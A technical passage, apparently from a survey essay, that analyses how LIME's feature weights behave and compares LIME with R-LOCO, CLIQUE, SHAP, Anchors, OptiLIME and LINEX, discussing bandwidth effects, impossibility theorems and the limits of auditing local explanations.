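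Sampling noise could explain small nonzero values. With 5,000 samples, the weights of unused features in this model should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. But a misprint in the coefficients seems more likely, because the discussion of the plot describes only x₃ as locally unused, which makes sense only if the coefficient of x₁ isn't zero. The plot's caption also gives the switch as x₅, while the discussion gives it as x₆. Their conclusion holds either way, because the formula gives x₄ a weight of 2.5. They describe a formula for LIME's weights on continuous piecewise linear models as work in progress, but the theorem above already covers such models for the default algorithm.

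In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) similarly say that a feature's importance for a case should be zero if changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. Their method, CLIQUE, replaces the feature's value with others from across its range, holds the other features fixed, and averages the change in the model's error. If none of the replacements changes the output, the error doesn't change either, so the score is zero. The replacement effect is also zero in this case, for the same reason.

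Bladen and colleagues compared CLIQUE with LIME on data that follow an AND rule. The outcome is 1 if v₁ and v₂ are both above −1/3, and 0 otherwise, with all features spread evenly between −1 and 1. When v₂ is below the threshold, changing v₁ does not affect the outcome. They trained a random forest on 400 such cases, and CLIQUE's score for v₁ was close to zero wherever v₂ was low. LIME, with ten bins per feature, showed no visible difference in the importance of v₁ between low and high values of v₂.

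The wide-bandwidth formula gives the same expectation. If v₁ is in a bin above the threshold, the rule returns 1 for two thirds of the samples in that bin and for four ninths of all samples. The weight is 10/9 of the difference between these two fractions, or about 0.25, whatever the value of v₂.

### Explaining by region

Amoukou and Brunel propose replacing LIME with R-LOCO, which builds on LOCO (leave out covariates), an established measure of a feature's importance across a whole dataset. LOCO fits one predictor with all the features and another without the feature in question, and compares how well they predict.

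R-LOCO gives each case a list of numbers that measure how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar lists, and the explanation for a case is the average list of its group. A new case joins the group whose members are closest to it.

In the switching example, suppose the groups match the two sides of the switch exactly and R-LOCO measures the loss in squared error. Every case with a negative x₆ then gets a score of 1.33 for x₂, 0 for x₄ and 2.42 for x₆. These scores describe what the model does there much better. Amoukou and Brunel proved that if a group lies entirely within one region of a piecewise linear model, its scores depend only on the formula for that region. If some members come from elsewhere, the error grows with their share of the group.

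The idea was tested on three synthetic models in which a switch determines which formula applies. In the simplest, the output is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ ≤ 0 and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ > 0. The test measured what share of the highest-scoring features for each case belonged to the active formula, excluding the switch itself. The figures are averages over 50 runs.

| | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
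|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LOCO, same scores for every case | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LIME scores 0.53 on the linear model, close to the 0.50 expected if its weights measure a difference of averages. At a wide bandwidth, the weights of x₁ to x₄ don't depend on the sign of x₆, so the top two features should belong to the active formula half the time. LOCO, which isn't designed to be local, also scores 0.50.

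If anything, leaving out the switch favored LIME. In the linear model, R-LOCO with perfect groups assigns x₆ as much importance as each of the two active features, while the wide-bandwidth LIME weight for x₆ is zero.

The gap between the top two rows shows how much the results depend on the grouping, especially when the model has interactions. Unlike LIME's weights, R-LOCO's scores have no sign, so a user can't tell whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The missing sign can also cause grouping errors. Amoukou and Brunel describe a model that returns x₂ when x₁ is positive or zero and −x₂ when it is negative. The effect of x₂ reverses, but the squared losses are identical on both sides, so the clustering can't separate them. They suggest adding the signed differences to each case's list.

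Nobody knows the active formula in real data, so the researchers masked features by setting them to zero and measured the change in an XGBoost model's error. On a diabetes dataset, masking R-LOCO's top features increased the error more than masking those chosen by any other method tested, including LIME. On California house prices, R-LOCO did best for the top three features, and another regional method did slightly better after that. Zero is not a neutral value for every feature, so I give these results less weight than the synthetic ones.

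### The right answer to a different question

The synthetic tests assume that the correct explanation consists of the features in the active formula. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge that variable importance has no ground truth, because people define it in several ways. LIME's low scores show that its weights measure something other than which features are in the formula, and that may still be worth measuring.

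Bladen and colleagues say that nonzero importance for a locally inactive feature is "not inherently a flaw", although it can lead to wrong local interpretations in some applications. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* calls the difference of averages reasonable for words, since a word that goes with much higher predictions is surely important. *What does LIME really see in images?* also calls it desirable for image patches, but warns that an important patch can get a weight near zero if the color that replaces it looks much the same.

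The AND rule illustrates when the contrast is useful. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan only if the applicant has a sufficient income and proof of address. It rejects an applicant who has a good income but no proof of address. Changing the income would not change that decision, so the local slope and the replacement effect of income are both zero. LIME would still show a positive bar for income and a negative one for the missing document. The positive bar is a distraction if the applicant wants to know what to fix, but it is correct if the question is which parts of the application generally count in its favor. A zero would hide the fact that the good income will matter once the applicant provides proof of address.

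The same goes for x₄ in the switching model. If x₆ is a measurement that could easily be positive next time, someone may well want to know that a high x₄ would then produce a high output.

This is a defense of the weights, but it makes them harder to call explanations of a single prediction. At a wide bandwidth, a feature's weight depends only on which of its four bins the instance falls in. For the switching model, every instance gets a weight of −2.5, −0.83, 0.83 or 2.5 for x₄, a weight of −1.0, −0.33, 0.33 or 1.0 for x₂, and zero for the other four features.

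A partial dependence plot, a standard tool for this kind of summary, shows the model's average output as one feature moves through its range and the others vary as they do in the data. For x₄ it would be a straight line with a slope of 2.5, which contains everything in the four LIME weights without the bins. Readers would also easily see that the plot describes the model in general. An analyst who wants average contrasts is probably better off with the plot, but would still need to check for interactions separately, because the line for x₆ would be flat.

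## The case that no local explanation can reveal a complex model's reliance

Changing LIME's settings can bring its weights closer to one sense of reliance or another. The most pessimistic view is that no setting helps enough, because a few numbers about one input can't adequately describe a complex model, whichever method produces them.

The switching model, which returns 2x₂ if x₆ is negative and 5x₄ otherwise, illustrates the worry. Compare it with the linear model

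h(x) = x₂ + 2.5x₄ − 1.45

at the same instance as before, where x₂ = 0.8, x₄ = 0.9 and x₆ = −0.4:

| | Switching model | h |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the instance | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| LIME weights of x₂, x₄ and x₆ (wide bandwidth) | 1.0, 2.5, 0 | 1.0, 2.5, 0 |
| Output if x₄ falls to −0.9 | 1.6 | −2.9 |
| Output if x₆ rises to 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The constant −1.45 shifts only the surrogate's intercept, which has no bar in the chart. The two models also have the same weights at all other instances, so a user could collect thousands of charts without learning which of the two models produced them.

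### When an explanation counts as informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turned this worry into a general test. The test starts with the set of all models the black box could be, given what the user already knows. This set might be all decision trees with at most three levels of splits, or all differentiable functions. The black box's output at the instance rules out every model with a different output there. The explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have received a different explanation. An explanation is *informative* if this second step makes the set strictly less complex.

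Their measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which learning theorists use to describe how well a set of functions F can fit pure noise. Draw n random inputs xᵢ from the data, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and look for the function in F that matches the labels best:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the score is 1 for a set of functions that can match any labels and 0 for a single function, because its outputs don't change with the coin flips.

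Suppose a black box has one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and returns 0 at the instance x = 0. The user knows that the black box is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. For one random input, the best-matching line has a slope of 1 or −1, so the complexity is the average of |x|, which is 0.5. Once the user learns the slope, only one line is left and the complexity falls to 0, so the slope is informative.

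If the user knows only that the black box is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after the user learns the slope. Consider any function that matches all the coin flips. None of the random inputs lands exactly on the instance, so there is a gap around it. Inside the gap, we can replace the function with the black box and join the two smoothly. The new function has the right output and slope at the instance and still matches all the coin flips. The join may have to be very steep, but the user has no grounds for ruling out steep functions.

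SHAP is harder to manipulate this way because it averages over large parts of the data. But its scores depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the instance. If the features are continuous, random inputs almost never share a value with the instance. A deep enough decision tree can put a tiny box around each random input, return the required label there, and restore the overall average by adjusting its output elsewhere.

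Günther and colleagues also studied Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors. An anchor is a rule such as "income above 40,000 and age between 30 and 50", together with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the instance.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function; any polynomial; a linear function with tiny wiggles | linear; a function with bounded, slowly changing gradients; a polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients |
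| SHAP | a tree of any depth; a sum of single-feature trees of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | a tree, even of unlimited depth |

The SHAP result has a small exception. If a tree returns the maximum output of 1 everywhere, its SHAP scores are all zero. Those scores imply that the average output is also 1, so only one model fits.

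The entry for sums of single-feature trees is surprising. For such a model, SHAP gives each feature's contribution at the instance, relative to that feature's average contribution. This is hard to improve on as a description of one prediction, but it still counts as uninformative because the trees' outputs could be anything at other feature values.

### What the theorems imply for LIME

None of these theorems covers LIME. Günther and colleagues mention LIME as a way of approximating a gradient. They expect their gradient results to extend to gradients smoothed over a small neighborhood, but LIME for tabular data doesn't stay within a small neighborhood by default.

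With a fixed random seed, LIME's chart depends only on the black box's outputs for 5,000 perturbed samples. If the features are continuous, a fresh draw of random inputs will include none of these samples. This means a deep enough tree can reproduce the 5,000 outputs, and therefore the chart, while fitting any labels on the fresh inputs. So LIME is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, at any bandwidth and any number of samples. The same is true for differentiable functions.

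But this argument does not depend on LIME fitting a linear model. A list of the black box's exact outputs on a million inputs would be uninformative for the same reason. If a function can do anything between the observed inputs, no finite set of observations restricts what it does there, so the problem is much more general than a flaw in explanations.

Real models can't represent every possible function. Every actual decision tree has a limited depth, which makes SHAP formally informative. However, the proof uses at least 2ᴷ random inputs for trees of depth K, which is about a billion for a depth of 30. An explanation counts as informative if the complexity falls at all, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure by how much. Their framework therefore doesn't settle whether a LIME chart is useful for a large but finite model.

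They also anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that all the popular methods compute explanations from the model's behavior at other inputs, so the explanations inevitably contain information about that behavior. This is true of LIME, but a LIME weight reflects an average over those inputs, whereas Rademacher complexity measures what a user can infer about individual outputs.

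### No better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered an easier task. A user only has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the instance, for example whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output, by applying some rule to the feature's score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a large class of methods, no rule beats a coin flip in the worst case. The rule's guaranteed success rates for the two descriptions add up to at most 1, which a user can also achieve by ignoring the score.

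The theorem makes two assumptions about the method:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output at the instance minus the average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- **Linearity:** if the black box is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

It also assumes that the baseline includes data outside the neighborhood the user cares about, and that the model could take a wide range of piecewise linear shapes outside that neighborhood, as neural networks can.

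The theorem requires a method to be complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. It doesn't apply to LIME with default bins, which is linear in the large-sample limit but not complete. In the two-feature example from the first section, the LIME weights add up to 0.63, while the output at the instance exceeds the average output by only 0.48.

Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behavior near the instance, then change the model further away until the feature's score reaches any value they like. The same method works on LIME. A model's output can either rise or fall with a feature in a narrow window around the instance, and changes elsewhere can keep the LIME weight the same, so the weight alone doesn't reveal the direction of the feature's effect near the instance.

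Trained models may not behave as badly as the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to infer whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more. The other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to random.

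The version of LIME in these tests didn't bin features and fitted its surrogate to 100 samples drawn close to the instance, so the good results don't transfer to the default algorithm. The image tests were also somewhat unfair to LIME, because each pixel was a separate feature and even the smallest images required fitting 784 weights to 100 samples. But exact gradients did no better, so a shortage of samples can't be the whole reason for the bad results on images.

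### Checking explanations from the outside

A rejected job applicant can't run LIME on the employer's model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked what a regulator or a group of applicants could verify by pooling cases. The auditor in their setup sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and an explanation for each, but can't query the model.

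Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around the instance plus a simple classifier that should agree with the black box within that region. An auditor wants to know for what share of cases the disagreement exceeds some tolerance, and measuring disagreement requires other cases from the same region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the data, the auditor needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. They prove that this many is enough, and that with substantially fewer, any auditor will fail at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations.

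The region an explanation covers can be extremely small. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

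The lower bound relies on explanations that assign one label to a whole box, as in Anchors, and are simpler than LIME's. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that LIME implicitly provides a linear classifier on a region, but LIME never reports that region, and its default proximity weights for tabular data have no natural cutoff. If the region is the whole range of the data, λ is 1 and the audit needs little data, but the auditor will probably find that the surrogate often disagrees with the black box. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the regions to be tiny, because a linear rule that explains one photo would correctly classify few others.

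These results matter for people outside the company, not for an analyst who can query the model at will. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model could audit the explanations. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model's decisions, which they consider necessary for trust but not sufficient.

### Ways out

One reply is to use explanations only for models that are known to be simple. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved. Then the output at a nearby point y satisfies

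|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)| ≤ (β/2) · ‖y − x‖².

If the slope is 2 and the feature moves by 0.5, the output rises by 1, give or take β/8. This prediction is useful if β is 1 but worthless if β is 100, although the gradient is formally informative in both cases. Gradients remain uninformative if only their size is limited, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still holds under that limit.

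This reply escapes the theorems completely, but it needs a guaranteed β, which LIME's queries can't provide. An explanation can also misread a very simple model, such as the switching model or h. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail on some extremely simple functions in which a group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

Another reply is to report where the explanation holds. An anchor with precision 1 does this, so it is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues proved that a gradient explanation similarly becomes informative for any differentiable function with bounded gradients if the provider also certifies a radius within which the gradient changes slowly. A linear surrogate with a certified box around it would have the same advantage over a LIME chart without one.

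Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) wrote such guarantees out in plain language in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. One of their cards, for a loan refused by a decision tree, advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that saving more would also work, that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and that a new job might change the outcome. They developed cards for SHAP and for counterfactuals (nearby inputs that get a different decision), but not for LIME.

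For a decision tree, the provider can read such a region off the splits. With a black box it's much harder, because no finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike in the model's output between the queried points. Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO finds its regions by clustering and doesn't certify them. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) instead proposes statistical bounds on how faithful an explanation is and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. These bounds allow for exceptions, so they are weaker than the guarantees in the theorems, but they may well be enough in practice.

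The most useful reply for LIME users is to ask a narrower question. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats an explanation as extra information for someone with a decision to make, and once the decision is clear, querying the model directly is often better. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of checking whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a model's output. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries will detect an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. A dozen queries are enough for a single feature.

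That test still assumes a limit on the model's steepness, but estimating the replacement effect doesn't require one. If the outputs are probabilities, an average over 5,000 random replacements is within 0.02 of the true average at least 96% of the time, however complex the model is. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a random sample's average. So the claim that nothing local can reveal a complex model's reliance is too broad. It is false for the replacement effect and only partly true for use, because a single pair of inputs can prove that the model uses a feature, but no number of pairs can prove that it doesn't.

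The claim is strongest for the local slope. A user can estimate a smooth model's slope from two very close queries, but can't use it to predict the effect of a change of any practical size without reliable information about how quickly the slope changes.

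## Whether any bandwidth gives the right weights

If the default weights describe the model too broadly, a smaller bandwidth makes distant samples count for less. This fixes the problem for some models, but for others no bandwidth brings the weights close to either the local slope or the replacement effect. According to *Green LIME* (2025), which applies experimental design to LIME's sampling, it is difficult or even impossible to specify a reasonable bandwidth without knowing the shape of the model's decision surface. LIME users rarely know that shape.

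### Why the default is close to the widest setting

At a very large bandwidth, all samples count equally. The default bandwidth comes close to this. For the switching model, which returns 2x₂ if x₆ is negative and 5x₄ otherwise, the default and a very large bandwidth give nearly the same feature weights.

LIME's default proximity weights range from 1 down to 0.41, but very few samples are near either end of that range. With 30 features, about 80% of samples fall outside the instance's bin on 20 to 25 of them, and these samples all have proximity weights between 0.48 and 0.55. The weights become more alike as the number of features increases.

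*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also concludes that the default bandwidth "cannot be regarded as truly local", because it exceeds 1 whenever there are two or more features. The conclusion is right for distances measured on LIME's codes, but exceeding 1 means little by itself, since a bandwidth is large or small only relative to the distances it applies to.

A wide bandwidth makes explanations stable. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared LIME with Kernel SHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP, and with feature ablation. In one group of cases, average sensitivity was 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP. But LIME's faithfulness scores varied more than those of the other two methods, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The study suggests that the bandwidth is a likely reason, which is plausible but a conjecture.

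### What a very narrow bandwidth measures

An instance's *cell* is the box formed by its bins on all features. A sample that falls outside the instance's bin on k features has a proximity weight of qᵏ, where q = exp(−1/(2ν²)). As the bandwidth ν shrinks, q approaches zero, so each additional feature outside the instance's bin reduces the sample's weight by a larger factor.

The two averages behind the LIME weight of feature j, A_in inside the instance's bin and A_out outside it, both become simple in the narrow limit:

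- A_in includes the samples in the instance's own cell, which have weight 1. All its other samples have a weight of q or less, so A_in approaches the average output in the cell.
- Every sample in A_out is outside the bin for feature j. The heaviest ones, with weight q, are inside the instance's bins for all the other features. The rest have a weight of q² or less, and an average depends only on relative weights. A_out therefore approaches the average output in the cells that differ from the instance's cell only in feature j.

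Without the ridge penalty and with enough samples, this gives

βⱼ → (average output in the instance's cell) − (average output in the cells that differ only in feature j).

Garreau and von Luxburg state instead that all the weights go to zero. This conflicts with their own result that the weights for linear models do not depend on the bandwidth. Their general formula amounts to pc/(pc − 1) · (A_in − A_all). The difference in brackets goes to zero, but so does pc − 1, which equals 3q with four bins. Their ratio converges to the contrast above.

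The surrogate need not collapse to a constant as the bandwidth shrinks, though people usually expect it to because only the instance's cell seems to count. All the samples in that cell have the same codes, so they determine only the sum of the intercept and the feature weights. Least squares can still adjust the individual feature weights to fit the samples with the next-largest kernel weights, however small those are.

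In the narrow limit, the weight of feature j is close to its replacement effect. The other features stay within their bins, though not at their exact values, while feature j takes values from the other three bins. Because these replacements exclude the instance's own bin, the weight is 4/3 of what it would be with replacements from all four. It differs from the local slope because the codes don't change when a value moves within its bin.

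### The switching model at different bandwidths

At the same instance as before, x₆ is −0.4, so x₄ has no effect on the output. One of the two negative bins of x₆ is the instance's own, so samples with a negative x₆ hold a share (1 + q)/(1 + 3q) of the total proximity weight. The LIME weights follow from that share:

β₂ = 2(1 + q)/(1 + 3q),  β₄ = 10q/(1 + 3q),  β₆ = −1.5(1 − q)/(1 + 3q).

The last column of the table shows roughly what fraction of each weight survives LIME's default ridge penalty with 5,000 samples.

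| Bandwidth | x₂ | x₄ | x₆ | Fraction left after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.84 (default) | 1.04 | 2.40 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.15 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.96 | −0.92 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 0.001 |
| *Replacement effect* | *1.6* | *0* | *−1.45* | – |

The ranking of x₂ and x₄ reverses at a bandwidth of about 0.6. At 0.25, the unpenalized weights match the replacement effects well, including the large negative effect of the switch, which does not appear at the default bandwidth. The weight of x₂ equals its local slope of 2, but only because the average of x₂ in its top bin happens to be exactly 1 higher than in the other bins.

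An auditor who wants to know which features the model uses at all would find both x₄ and x₆ by running LIME at several bandwidths, because the wide limit misses x₆ and the narrow limit misses x₄.

The good match at 0.25 depends on very few samples. Six features with four bins each make 4,096 cells, but only the instance's own cell and the 18 that differ from it in one feature matter. On average, about 23 of the 5,000 samples land in these 19 cells, fewer than four for each feature's comparison. Even without the penalty, the weight of x₂ would typically vary by about 0.5 between runs. Changing one feature at a time would estimate this contrast much better, because each feature would get over 800 of the 5,000 queries.

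### Why the weights vanish in practice

The penalty explains the collapse that people see at narrow bandwidths. The codes are uncorrelated in the weighted sample, so for large samples a penalty of λ shrinks every weight by about the same factor:

penalized weight ≈ βⱼ · S/(S + λ), with S = n · cᵈ · r(1 − r) and r = 1/(pc).

Here n is the number of samples, cᵈ is their average proximity weight, and r is the share of the total proximity weight inside the instance's bin for one feature. S measures how much information the weighted sample holds about a feature. At the default bandwidth, S is about 520 in the switching model, so a penalty of λ = 1 makes no practical difference. At a bandwidth of 0.25, S is about 0.0012, and the same penalty reduces the weight of x₂ from 2.0 to about 0.002. LIME would need about four million samples to keep half of the original weight.

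Garreau and von Luxburg used the default penalty in their experiments. When they plotted the weights for a wine model against the bandwidth, the weights fell to zero at narrow bandwidths. The penalty would be expected to produce this result, so the plot is not evidence that unpenalized weights vanish.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) tested the penalty in *OptiLIME*. They fitted a polynomial to points from a wavy curve, then explained it using LIME without bins, once with λ = 1 and once with λ = 0. At small bandwidths, the penalty flattened the explanation and made the fit much worse. They argue that LIME doesn't need a penalty because the black box's outputs contain no noise. This goes a bit too far, because when there are few samples, whatever a linear surrogate can't fit acts like noise. But they are right that the default penalty distorts explanations at small bandwidths.

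Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) also report in *s-LIME* that the surrogate may degenerate as the bandwidth approaches zero, and they propose a modified LIME to reconcile locality with fidelity. Setting λ to zero removes the shrinkage but still leaves few useful samples. GLIME, another variant, draws samples near the instance instead of drawing them everywhere and giving most of them little weight.

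### A model that no bandwidth can fix

The switching model is a favorable case, because the switch is at x₆ = 0, on the edge of a bin. Suppose the model changes formulas at −0.3 instead. For the instance, with x₆ = −0.4, the model still computes 2x₂, so x₄ still has no effect on the output. But the instance's bin for x₆ runs from −0.5 to 0, and about 65% of the samples in that bin are now on the other side of the switch.

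| | x₂ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME weight, wide limit | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| LIME weight, narrow limit | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Replacement effect | 1.6 | 0 |
| Local slope | 2 | 0 |

The feature with no effect gets by far the larger weight at every bandwidth. A smaller bandwidth can reduce the influence of the other cells, but it cannot divide the instance's own cell, which contains both formulas.

### When the bandwidth can change a sign

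Garreau and von Luxburg showed in *Explaining the Explainer* that the choice of bandwidth can make LIME give zero weight to a feature that a linear model uses. When they lowered the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 for the black box 10x₁ − 10x₂, the weight of x₂ dropped to zero. The weight of x₁ stayed clearly nonzero, so the smaller bandwidth had not driven every weight to zero.

They based the proximity weights on the feature values themselves. A narrower bandwidth then moves the feature's weighted average from its overall mean towards the instance's value. If that average reaches the midpoint of the instance's bin, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal, and the LIME weight is zero whatever the coefficient. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an instance value of about 0.43 in a bin from 0 to 0.67, this happens at a bandwidth of 0.53.

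At still narrower bandwidths, the feature's weight has the wrong sign. Most of the samples outside the bin that still affect the fit are just above it. If the model's output rises with the feature, these samples have higher outputs than those inside the bin, so LIME gives the feature a negative weight.

This can't happen with the default proximity weights, which depend only on the codes. For a given feature, they therefore discount every sample outside the bin by the same factor, no matter how far outside it is, and that factor cancels when LIME takes the average. The same is true for any sum of single-feature functions, as Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas for additive models confirm.

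The bandwidth therefore affects LIME's default explanations only through interactions between features, apart from sampling noise and the ridge penalty. So if two bandwidths give clearly different ratios between the weights, the model contains interactions, and no single list of weights describes it fully. Ratios are safer to compare than sizes because the penalty shrinks all the weights together.

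Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME with its default proximity weights to explain a kernel regressor trained on the wine data. The regressor is a sum of smooth bumps that each depend on all the features. The third feature's weight changed sign as they varied the bandwidth. They call this worrying because a user who trusts the chart would draw opposite conclusions at different bandwidths, and the affected weights can be large enough to appear among the top features.

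Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features, and used LIME to explain its predictions for the rest. They set the bandwidth to the median distance between applicants. When they halved it, 20% of the LIME weights changed sign.

This probably overstates the effect of the bandwidth. If the researchers had standardized the features, the median distance would have been around 6.3, and half of that is close to the package's default of 3.4 for 20 features. If they had kept the original units, loan amounts would have made the median distance far larger. With LIME's default distance, both bandwidths would be close to the wide limit and give nearly the same weights. Amoukou and Brunel don't report how many signs flip when LIME runs twice at the same bandwidth, so sampling noise in weights near zero could account for many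 of the flips.

### Without bins, narrower means closer to the slope

With binning off, a small bandwidth can recover local slopes, as in Kopper's sine-wave simulation. Bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.1 worked well there, while those of 0.5 and above produced lines that described the whole curve.

Kopper then tried three simulated datasets with several correlated features:

- **A linear model** with coefficients 4, −3 and 5. Any bandwidth worked unless it was very small.
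- **A model with one bend**, where the slope of x₁ is 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. Bandwidths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the local slope. Larger ones moved the weight towards 2.5, the average of the two slopes, and smaller ones gave unstable results.
- **A model with two bends**, where the slope of x₂ changes from −4 to 3 to −3. The range of bandwidths that worked was much narrower.

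Kopper recommends the smallest bandwidth that gives stable weights. This is sensible if the user wants local slopes, but correctness is harder to check than stability. In the simulations, Kopper could tell which stable weights were right because the true slopes were known.

On real data, an explanation that is both stable and local may not exist. Kopper trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and recorded which three features LIME selected at bandwidths from almost 0 to 20. For one day, the selection settled on temperature, wind speed and weather at bandwidths between 0.5 and 1. For many other days, the selection went straight from unstable to global as the bandwidth grew. At large bandwidths, the top three always included temperature and humidity, along with either wind speed or season.

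### When the neighborhood has the wrong center

Changing the width of the neighborhood may not help if the neighborhood is centered on the wrong place. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, studied surrogates meant to approximate a classifier's decision boundary near an instance. They argue that the problem goes beyond parameters and sampling distributions, and propose centering the samples on the part of the boundary relevant to the prediction.

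Suppose a classifier labels a machine as safe only at temperatures between 30 and 50 degrees, and the instance is at 40. A straight line fitted to samples spread symmetrically around 40 has a slope of zero at every bandwidth, even though temperature alone determines the label. A small neighborhood contains neither boundary, and a large one contains both, whose effects cancel. Samples centered on 50 would give a negative slope, which correctly shows that the machine becomes unsafe above 50 degrees.

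The new center also changes what the weights mean. They now describe which changes matter at the decision boundary, rather than how the output responds at the instance. That suits someone who wants a different decision, but for someone asking about small changes to the current input, zero was the correct weight.

### Choosing a bandwidth automatically

Visani and colleagues designed OptiLIME to choose the bandwidth for the user. They observed that a larger bandwidth makes LIME's weights more stable between runs but lowers the surrogate's R². The user sets a target for R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the largest bandwidth that meets it. In their one-feature example, it tried 20 random bandwidths, refined the search 40 times, and returned a bandwidth of about 0.3.

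They also applied it to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 health measurements. For a 65-year-old, one more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points, compared with 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a smaller bandwidth to reach the same R² and was less stable. The two figures therefore describe neighborhoods of different sizes, which could explain some of the gap between them.

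A target for R² makes sense for smooth models without bins, because as the neighborhood shrinks, the model looks more like a straight line and the weights approach its local slopes. With bins, R² can fall even as the weights approach their narrow-bandwidth limits. In the original switching model, with the switch at 0 and no penalty, R² is 0.29 at the default bandwidth and peaks at about 0.58 near a bandwidth of 0.35, so no bandwidth reaches the target of 0.9. At a bandwidth of 0.25, R² drops to about 0.10, although the weights of x₂ and x₄ are closer to their limits than at 0.35. It drops because nearly all the proximity weight is now in the instance's own cell, where the surrogate is constant but the model's output still varies with x₂.

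Garreau and von Luxburg instead suggest large bandwidths, to avoid the range where weights vanish or change sign, and consider the default satisfactory. Large bandwidths do make the weights stable, but in the switching model they also take them furthest from the replacement effects. The advice is good for anyone who wants average contrasts across the data. The penalty causes the weights to vanish, so the risk of vanishing weights is not by itself a reason to prefer a large bandwidth.

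*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) presents LINEX, a method that checks whether a feature's effect has a consistent direction. LINEX fits two linear surrogates, each to a different set of samples near the instance. The surrogates take turns adjusting their weights, each trying to make the sum of the two fit its own samples, and no weight can exceed a fixed size. If the two sets pull a feature's weight in opposite directions, the surrogates' weights for that feature reach the limit with opposite signs and sum to zero.

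Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that, if the features are independent in both sets and another constraint is loose enough, the final weight depends only on the slopes u and v that ordinary least squares would give on each set:

final weight = 0 if u and v have opposite signs, and otherwise whichever of the two is closer to zero.

Slopes of 3 and −2 give a weight of 0, and slopes of 3 and 2 give a weight of 2. This method is deliberately cautious because its designers have in mind people who act on explanations. They consider it senseless to tell one loan applicant to earn more and a nearly identical one to earn less.

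How well this works depends on where the two sets come from. In their experiments, Dhurandhar and colleagues resampled both from the same perturbed samples, so the sets cover the same neighborhood and differ only by chance. With many samples, u and v are practically equal, and LINEX returns much the same weight as ordinary LIME, even if the model's slope changes sign within the neighborhood. The filter mostly removes features whose average slope is too close to zero to determine its sign. This helps protect against noise, but it's a weaker check than the theorem might suggest.

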